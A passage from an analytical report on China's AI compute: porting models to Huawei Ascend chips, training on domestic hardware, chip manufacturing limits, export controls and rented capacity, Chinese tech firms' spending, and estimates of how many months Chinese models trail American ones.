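Engineers then have to check the numbers. Two correct programs can give slightly different answers because they round at different points or add numbers in a different order. These small differences are harmless, but a faulty kernel can produce errors of similar size that build up over many layers. Teams therefore compare the two versions operation by operation and rerun standard tests on the whole model. It is easier to tell a bug from ordinary variation when the software guarantees identical output from identical input. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reported that DeepInfer's October release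 had two features that do this, but both worked only on Nvidia's chips.

Debugging is the least predictable part. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but the teams could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Poor early results can come from immature software rather than weak chips. Shan and colleagues recorded that engineers working on software for AMD's chips improved V4's performance more than a hundredfold by day 26 after its release.

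One researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Ascend adds at least 50 per cent to a project's time and cost. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which repeats this estimate from the South China Morning Post, reports that the work required varies widely. Moving an openly available model may take a few developers only some extra weeks, because they can modify the code and build on other people's work. A difficult move without access to the source code could take about ten engineers more than half a year. These are informal estimates from people in the industry, and nobody appears to have measured the added time and cost across a sample of projects.

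Most of this cost is fixed, so small companies pay more per chip. Ten engineers working for half a year would cost about $1 million, assuming $200,000 a year each. That is about $60 per chip for a company with 16,000 chips, but $10,000 per chip for a company with 100, which is more than a quarter of the assumed price of the hardware. For a large developer, the delay may matter more than the salaries, since its competitors keep improving their models in the meantime.

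TileLang, which lets several chipmakers support the same source code, and DeepSeek's published libraries reduce this work. More than ten Chinese chipmakers supported the SenseNova Loop-9B model on the day the Chinese company SenseTime released it in November 2026. But Global Times reports that such support still needs separate tuning for each chip. It cites a Chinese government research academy that considers moving models between platforms costly because chip designs and software remain relatively closed.

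The version of DeepInfer that DeepSeek published handles only V4.1 Flash, and on Huawei hardware it needs the new 950 chips. A company with another model or a 910C system can reuse ideas and some kernels but has to do the rest of the work itself. The public attention code also lacks a hand-tuned routine that DeepSeek uses internally, and the whole service is up to 5 per cent slower without it, according to TMTPost.

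Experts disagree about how far Huawei's software has come. Shan and Patel, who tested the 950PR and examined DeepSeek's libraries in October 2026, call the Ascend ecosystem mature and well developed. Epoch AI still considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The two assessments are easier to reconcile if Huawei's software is mature for the models DeepSeek's engineers have worked on and much less mature elsewhere. Epoch AI accepts that the gap could narrow as Chinese laboratories push Ascend to its limits and expose its faults.

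### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese companies now use domestic chips widely for inference, but their use in training lags behind. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that none of the country's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. Pre-training is the first and most expensive phase, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason or use tools, and usually takes much less computation.

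The best-documented large attempt is LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for any one token, and Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. With over 35 trillion tokens of data, the usual approximation gives

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Meituan did not name the chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, and Cunningham concludes that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar. He estimates that the run took 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, and finds the company's account technically consistent. Meituan also says the run never had to return to an earlier saved version, which outsiders cannot verify. It has not disclosed how long the run took, how often chips failed or how much of their capacity it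 used.

Other examples are smaller or concern different phases:

| Model | Chinese chips used | Work done on them |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | over 50,000, probably of the Ascend 910B class | pre-training |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | about 6,000 Ascend | a large training run |
| DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 (Huawei-led team) | 1,000 Ascend 910C | post-training of all parameters |
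| GLM-5.3-Flash (Zhipu) | 100,000, make not stated | trial service before release |

The DeepSeek entry rests on an announcement by the Shenzhen government, which supports the local chip industry (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Global Times cites GLM-5.3-Flash as evidence that domestic chips are increasingly used to train models, but the trial it describes sounds like inference, because the model "ran" on the cluster and processed 62 trillion tokens.

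Chinese-designed chips may also contain foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of a Huawei 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Successful training on 910-series chips is therefore good evidence that Huawei's designs and software work, but weaker evidence that China can manufacture such chips alone.

Training is harder than inference partly because it takes more arithmetic. Training on a token takes about six operations per active parameter, compared with about two for generating one, because the system must also work out how to change each parameter. Training processes many tokens together, as prefill does, so fast memory compensates less for slow arithmetic than it does in decode.

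Training also requires all the chips in a cluster to exchange updates at every step, so a single slow machine can hold up thousands of others. If each chip and its connections failed on average once in five years, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have a failure about every 53 minutes. After a serious failure, engineers have to restart from the last saved version of the model and repeat the lost work. In an inference service, separate groups of chips run their own copies of the model, so if one group fails, the others keep working. Numerical faults also do more damage in training, because an error that would spoil one answer in inference can distort the parameters on which all later training builds.

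These difficulties leave much of a chip's capacity unused. Huawei reported that a well-tuned training run used about 30 per cent of its chips' theoretical computing capacity. If the system also loses 40 per cent of its time to failures and restarts, which is within Cunningham's range, only 18 per cent of that capacity goes towards training. Cunningham estimates from a model that a GB300 has eight to ten times the training throughput of a 910C or 950DT. Nobody has published measurements from comparable training runs on Nvidia and Huawei chips, so this estimate is less certain than the threefold gap in inference.

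Cunningham estimates that a training run on the scale of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 requires 2.4 × 10^25 operations. This would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 33 to 146 days depending on failures and efficiency. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish it in about five days. Forty-nine days is tolerable for one run, but a laboratory also trains many smaller models to test its ideas, and the final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's computation. Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for much of a year, could support the whole project.

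Huawei's Ascend chips are better suited to post-training than to pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a common post-training method, the model generates many possible answers and learns from those that score well. Most of the time goes to generating the answers, which is ordinary inference and can be split among independent groups of chips. A laboratory with few Nvidia chips can therefore keep them for pre-training and move much of its other work to Ascend. Cunningham sees signs that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia's hardware for their most important training runs.

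## How much computing power China can make or rent

Huawei can make up for its weaker chips by selling more of them, so quantity matters as much as quality. Most estimates put its 2025 output between 200,000 and 400,000 AI chips, while Nvidia made about 4.5 million. Chinese companies have supplemented domestic supply with older Nvidia chips, licensed imports, smuggled chips and computing capacity rented abroad. In November 2026 they lost the licensed imports and much of the rented capacity.

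### Why China cannot simply make more chips

To make a chip, a lithography machine projects the pattern of the circuit through a lens onto a silicon wafer. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is

w = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k is a factor for the rest of the process that cannot go below 0.25. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so they cannot print lines narrower than about 36 nanometres. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, which puts their limit at about 10. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell those to China.

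"7 nanometres" is the name of a generation of circuits whose finest lines are about 20 nanometres wide. To make lines this fine, SMIC builds up the finest layers in several steps, with extra rounds of coating and etching. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips the same way before it switched to extreme ultraviolet lithography. The extra steps take more machine time per wafer, and each one is another chance to misalign the pattern.

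SMIC could make more wafers if it had more machines, but export controls cover many of the ones it needs. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese toolmakers' share of China's chip-equipment market to rise from 26 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2028, according to Freedom Bunker, a website that reposts market commentary. Foreign companies would still supply most of the equipment.

Many of the chips on a finished wafer do not work. A simple model of the share that do is

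Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of one piece of silicon and D is the number of defects per unit of area. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, so suppose it is 0.3 per square centimetre. About 14 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre pieces in Huawei's 910C would then be free of defects, compared with 30 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the 950. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger pieces or 143 of the smaller ones. Since each chip needs two, one wafer gives about five 910Cs or 21 950s. The 950DT has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C, but the wafer as a whole yields at least twice as much.

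McGuire suggested that the 950's lower TPP might mean SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. The calculation is consistent with that, but it also shows that making a weaker chip can be a sensible response to the problem. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a designer can switch off a faulty section of a chip and sell the chip as a lower grade.

Memory may limit China's production of AI chips more than processor manufacturing does. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and America's Micron make almost all of the world's supply, and American rules restrict their sales to China. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, is trying to make HBM, which requires thinning the memory chips, running thousands of vertical connections through them and bonding them in a stack without damaging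 any. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT might make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Goldman's China sales desk calls Huawei's memory design a potential solution, but says that its yields and mass production are unproven.

The last step is packaging, which joins the processors and memory on a shared base. If each of the ten parts of a 910C attaches correctly 98 per cent of the time, only 82 per cent of the packages work, and each failure wastes good parts. The number of finished 910Cs is therefore

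q × min(S / 2, H / 8, P)

where S is the number of working pieces of silicon, H the number of HBM stacks, P the number of chips the packaging lines can handle and q the share that survive packaging. Only the scarcest of the three inputs matters. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million pieces of silicon in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. On those figures, more lithography machines would have added nothing to Huawei's output that year.

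Some of that silicon came from TSMC in Taiwan, which made nearly 3 million pieces for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American rules, according to McGuire. That is enough for up to 1.5 million 910Cs, so Huawei's sales in 2025 are a poor measure of how much SMIC can make. SMIC's capacity will become clearer as Huawei uses up the TSMC stockpile and moves to the 950.

### McGuire's estimate and the record of 2026

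McGuire estimated each company's yearly output of computing power by multiplying the number of chips it would make by their TPP. For Nvidia, he started from Jensen Huang's statement that the company would make 4 to 5 million chips in 2025. He then assumed that production would grow by 50 per cent a year, and that each new design would make up 20 per cent of production in its first year and 80 per cent in its second. For Huawei, he used the highest public estimate of 2025 output as his median case and doubled it for his high case.

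| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

One passage of the essay rounds the 2026 figure to 5 per cent instead of 4. In the high case, Huawei's output grows fivefold, but its share still falls because McGuire expects Nvidia's chips to improve much faster. In the median case, the share starts below 3 per cent and drops to 1 per cent by 2027.

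Nobody outside Huawei has an exact count of its AI chip output for 2026, but two figures from the company allow a rough check of McGuire's estimates. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C. If each is a CloudMatrix 384, they contain at least 384,000 chips. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes 900,000 910Cs over 2025 and 2026, which is possible if many went into smaller servers. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that Huawei was preparing for about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. That would pay for 600,000 chips at $20,000 each, Epoch AI's assumed price for a 950DT, or more if Huawei sold many of the cheaper 950PR. At 2 million chips, the average price would be $6,000. Huawei's output was therefore probably closer to McGuire's median case than to his high one.

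Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about $12 billion every ten days. That was up 110 per cent in a year, so McGuire's assumption of 50 per cent more chips may have been too low, though part of the increase came from higher prices per chip. He probably also expected Nvidia's new Rubin chips too soon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that this was Rubin's first quarter of production shipments, and that Rubin brought in less than a fifth of data-centre revenue. Rubin therefore cannot have made up 20 per cent of Nvidia's chips over the whole year. The two errors have opposite effects on his estimate, and no public count of chips shows which was larger.

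McGuire's use of TPP also affects the result. DeepSeek measured a Blackwell-class chip at 2.7 times the 950DT's performance in inference, but the chip has between 4.4 and 5.6 times the TPP. If the same differences held across all Nvidia and Huawei chips, a 4 per cent share by TPP would equal about 7 or 8 per cent in inference. In training, where Cunningham estimates a gap of eight to ten times, it would equal only 2 or 3 per cent.

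These percentages compare two companies, but they are often mistaken for a comparison of China with the United States. China has other chip designers, including Cambricon, Enflame and Alibaba's T-Head. American companies also have accelerators from AMD, Google and Amazon. Customers worldwide use Nvidia's chips, including Chinese companies that rent them abroad. The percentages also cover only one year's production, so they leave out the chips each country already has.

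Epoch AI estimated in April 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked and China about 15 per cent. The remaining tenth was in the rest of the world, including the European Union. The data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and showed where the machines were located, not who used them. China's share was still several times larger than Huawei's production relative to Nvidia's would suggest, and foreign chips explain much of the difference.

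### Old stocks, licensed imports and smuggled chips

Chinese companies bought chips heavily before each new American restriction. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in May 2025 that the company had a fairly strong stock of chips from earlier purchases and could train good models on smaller clusters than American companies thought necessary, according to Liberal.gr's *Η μάχη για την AI*. In the same month the Financial Times reported that Chinese stocks of Nvidia chips could support AI development only until early 2026. A fixed stock soon becomes inadequate, even though the chips still work, because frontier training runs use more computing power each year. McGuire puts that growth at a factor of 4.2 a year, so a cluster just big enough for one frontier run would supply less than a quarter of the computing power needed for the equivalent run a year later.

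ByteDance, which owns TikTok, bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese firm. Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*, citing The Information, reports that Chinese regulators then barred it from using them in new data centres. Both Beijing and Washington have thus limited China's supply of foreign chips.

Licensed sales turned out to be small. McGuire had calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales, about 2 per cent of its revenue for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. Their combined TPP would be roughly an eighth of Huawei's 2026 output in McGuire's median case.

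Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Judging by prices, supply has not kept up with demand. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

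### Rented capacity before and after the November rule

Renting let Chinese companies use Nvidia's newest chips legally. Asia Financial cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres in 2025, and that the practice grew steadily after the United States restricted sales of the H20 that April. The Chinese companies leased the data centres from non-Chinese owners. DeepSeek instead trained in China, because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips early.

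The Institute for Progress estimates that rented capacity could provide up to a quarter of China's AI computing power at the end of 2026. To replace a quarter, Chinese companies would have to increase their computing power from all other sources by a third. Losing the rented capacity would also mainly affect training, for which they most need Nvidia's chips.

Before the American government acted, Nvidia had already said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Singh, citing CNBC, reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that chip sellers went further after the rule on remote access came out on 16 November. They told specialised cloud companies to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying chips. The rule permits rentals below its threshold, but the sellers probably found it safer to avoid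 Chinese customers than to work out how much computing power each one was using.

Other customers appear to be renting chips meant for Chinese tenants. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that Asian cloud companies began offering these chips to American customers, and that the rental price of a B300 fell by about 7 per cent in a month. The fall was small, which suggests that developers outside China will use much of this capacity.

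Nvidia also ended its licensed sales to China a day after the rule came out. Kress gave no reason (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). The American licences still existed, so the decision reflects political pressure on Nvidia more than Chinese demand.

### How Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance responded

The most detailed account of the Chinese response is *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report of 2 December carried by AsiaOne. It relies on four unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost access altogether. Huawei would remain its largest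 domestic supplier, and Enflame, which Tencent partly owns, might get more orders.

Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad and now intends to put more money into T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips of its own design while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

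Such a shift would reduce the computing power Tencent gets for its money. Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, that buys roughly 55,000 of Nvidia's B300s or 110,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. If a B300 does 2.7 times as much inference as a 950DT, the Huawei chips would give Tencent about a quarter less inference. If a B300 does eight times as much training, Tencent would get about three quarters less training.

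Tencent's executives described the effects in similar terms. On the company's earnings call of 18 November, its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the rule would do little harm to the cloud business, which mainly runs inference on domestic chips, according to Head Topics' *Tencent Q3 Revenue Misses Estimates*. Lau said the rule would probably slow work on Tencent's next large model in the near term and that it "sets everyone back in China."

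Shifting spending to domestic chips will be easier than obtaining them. Reuters' sources said that domestic production could not keep up with demand. Because of the new American limits on foreign factories, TSMC has also suspended some orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive accelerator. If ByteDance, T-Head and Enflame cannot use TSMC or Samsung to make the chips they design, they have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity, and new designs will not increase the number of chips China can make.

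The companies may therefore invest less in total. Three of the sources expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term data-centre capacity target of 20 gigawatts. The companies would have less reason to cut back if Huawei's chips were a ready substitute.

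### Capital spending

The cuts would follow a year of very rapid growth. Tencent's capital spending rose from about 32 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion in the third, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. The nine-month total of 166 billion yuan, or about $25 billion, was more than twice its capital spending in all of 2025. Tencent also prepaid for computing power. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* reports that free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter and would have been plus 16.9 billion without these prepayments, so they came to 86 billion.

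ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, including 85 billion for AI processors, as City AM's *TikTok owner eyes $23bn AI spend amid Nvidia chip uncertainty* reported in December 2025. Alibaba had pledged $53 billion for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*.

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent over $300 billion in 2025, City AM reports, while ByteDance spent 150 billion yuan, or roughly $21 billion. McGuire put American cloud companies' investment in AI data centres at seven times that of their Chinese competitors. He cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that the ratio would reach nine by 2027 because Chinese spending would hardly grow. The forecast underestimated Chinese spending in 2026, at least for Tencent. If Tencent and Alibaba cut back in 2027,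 the slowdown may come a year later than forecast.

The American companies' spending has also grown. Nvidia's "hyperscale" customers, mostly the largest American cloud companies, paid it $60.1 billion in the quarter to October. That is about five times Tencent's total capital spending in its latest quarter, and it excludes what those customers bought from other suppliers.

### Market shares and the forecasts for 2028

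Nvidia's position in China changed several times within two years. Before the export controls, it earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue there, according to McGuire. Huang later reported that its share of the Chinese accelerator market had fallen to zero, and licensed sales in 2026 raised it only briefly. Chinese suppliers, the largest of which is Huawei, now make nearly all legal sales of data-centre accelerators in the country.

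The bank JPMorgan forecasts that locally made chips will meet about 80 per cent of China's demand for AI infrastructure by 2028, up from about 40 per cent in 2025. This forecast also comes second-hand, from Freedom Bunker, which does not explain how the bank measures demand. A higher domestic share would not necessarily mean that chips are plentiful. If Chinese companies can buy hardly any foreign chips, the domestic share rises even if domestic output stays the same.

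Local governments are also planning purchases. The southern province of Guangdong aims to have more than 1,000 exaflops of computing power by 2028 and 2,500 by 2030, measured in 16-bit operations. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, so the 2028 target would take about 1.3 million 910Cs. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips for the whole country in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. Guangdong already has some of the capacity it needs, but a single province could still use a large part of Huawei's output.

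Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Lau expects the domestic supply chain to catch up eventually, and that Tencent plans to keep investing in computing power until 2028. McGuire expects the shortage to get worse, because demand is growing exponentially while Chinese production grows more slowly. Both may be right, since Lau is talking about whether suppliers can fill orders and McGuire about how far China is from the American frontier.

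### Two readings of the shortage

Defenders of export controls say the shortage proves that controls work, and events since November give them good evidence. Tencent and Alibaba had set aside large sums for Nvidia's chips even though they could already order from Huawei, and when Washington restricted access, they considered spending less overall. Companies with good substitutes would not do this. But pressure from Beijing has also kept Nvidia's chips out of Chinese data centres, and the evidence does not separate its effect from that of the American rules.

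The same shortage guarantees demand for Chinese chipmakers, as Huang has warned. Enflame's shares rose 20 per cent after the Reuters report, according to Mint's *China's AI race*. Chinese designers once had to persuade Tencent to accept a worse chip, but Tencent now has few alternatives. The designers can borrow against future orders, hire programmers and learn from producing more chips. Lau himself made this argument, saying the restrictions would speed up the development of Chinese semiconductors.

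The two readings apply to different periods. In 2027 SMIC and CXMT can make only what their existing machines allow, so extra orders will mostly lengthen waiting times and raise prices. Over five or ten years the profits can pay for new factories, but only if the factories can get equipment. Even on Goldman's forecast, foreign toolmakers would have 62 per cent of the Chinese market in 2028. How much Huawei gains from guaranteed demand therefore depends on how well the United States, the Netherlands and Japan enforce their controls on chipmaking tools, and on how quickly Chinese toolmakers can replace the blocked tools.

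## Whether less computing power means slower progress in models

In 2026, China's best models were about half a year behind America's, a short lag for a country with so few chips. America's AI computing power is roughly 16 times China's, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about the risks of AI.

As long as China's models lag behind America's by the same amount, they are improving as fast as America's. A shortage of computing power slows their progress only if China's computing power, or its skill in using that power, grows more slowly than America's.

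### How far behind Chinese models were

For most estimates of the lag, an evaluator gives many models the same sets of problems, called benchmarks, and combines each model's results into a single score. The evaluator then looks up when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score.

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

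In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. This is nearly a comparison of Chinese models with American ones, because the leading open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1, were Chinese. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

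That test makes it easy for an open model to count as having caught up. Epoch AI redraws its benchmark results at random many times, and the open model has to win in only 5 per cent of the draws. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The gap in points suggests a lag of about seven months, since open models were 8 points behind on average and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

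American government evaluators found a longer lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

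p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's ability scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a problem by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given problem were about 14 times V4's.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked only two months behind. DeepSeek's suite and CAISI's differ mainly in how well a developer could prepare for them. On three public sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test written by CAISI in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI belongs to the same department as the agency that enforces the chip controls, so it has an interest in the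 outcome, but it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months on reasoning tests falls between the estimates from the two suites.

The next leading Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June 2026 model matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The American and British governments also test how well models can attack computers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks. It was almost seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

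UK AISI warned that this narrowing might not last, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, gave an early indication of whether it would. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, but the best American models did so for about 20. The evaluators ran only a few tests and did not convert the difference into months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

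| Evaluator | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
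| Epoch AI | September 2026 | open-weight and closed models, photographs of half-built furniture | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | autumn 2026 | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

### Why other comparisons show almost no gap

Some widely quoted figures make American and Chinese models look nearly equal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the two countries' top models as almost completely closed, and Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-owned China Daily was reporting a gap of around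 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

These figures are compatible with a lag of six months. A benchmark has a highest possible score, and as both sides approach it, the difference between them has to shrink. On a set of difficult science questions in CAISI's evaluation, V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, a gap of only six percentage points, but V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes. A year later both might score 99 with the follower still six months behind. A lag in months is therefore a more useful measure of whether China is keeping pace.

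Measuring lags in months also has problems, because developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, and Chinese developers appear to do so more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. For example, on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, its K3 model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A week later, the British and American institutes published their much less favorable results.

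Private tests can understate a model's ability. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured copy scores worse than the original. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on rented servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce the developer's score on a public test. UK AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

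Unreleased models are harder to account for. American laboratories sometimes withhold their strongest models or limit them to a few customers, for safety or commercial reasons. If an American laboratory holds a model back for three months and a Chinese laboratory releases its model immediately, a six-month gap between the releases means a nine-month gap in development.

All these figures also measure how long ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model does now. Only later releases will show how long China takes to match today's American models. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3 came out ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats it as a sign of how fast such a lead can shrink. But K3 did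 not close the gap on cyber tasks, which Amodei's estimate was about.

Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up. The measurements do show Chinese models behind, but they do not show the gap steadily widening or narrowing, because most of the differences between measurements are no larger than the differences between methods.

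Being behind on benchmarks also matters less to customers than to governments. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the chip analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic commercially successful. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's earlier R1 model for economically valuable work.

### A simple model of the lag

A short calculation shows how a shortage of computing power turns into a lag. Suppose the leader's effective compute (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor g each year. The follower has 1/R as much. The follower is then where the leader was L years ago, when the leader also had 1/R of what it has now. Over those L years the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of R, so

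g^L = R, and therefore L = ln(R) / ln(g)

Suppose that computing power at the frontier grows fivefold each year and better algorithms triple what each unit can do. Then g is 15, and a leader with ten times the follower's effective compute is

ln(10) / ln(15) ≈ 0.85 years

ahead, or about 10 months. If both sides keep growing by a factor of 15, R stays at 10 and the lag stays at 10 months for as long as that lasts.

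Now suppose the follower's computing power grows only threefold a year, while the leader's still grows fivefold. After a year, R has risen to 10 × 5/3, or about 16.7, and the lag to 12.5 months. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor of 9 a year and the leader's by 15, so in this case the follower advances at only about four fifths of the leader's pace (ln(9)/ln(15) ≈ 0.81).

Both growth rates are uncertain. Fivefold annual growth in computing power is probably a little high, since McGuire puts the growth of frontier training runs at 4.2 times a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train in early 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 in mid-2025, which is growth of 3.9 times a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result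 about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that range implies that a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power lags by 8 to 13 months.

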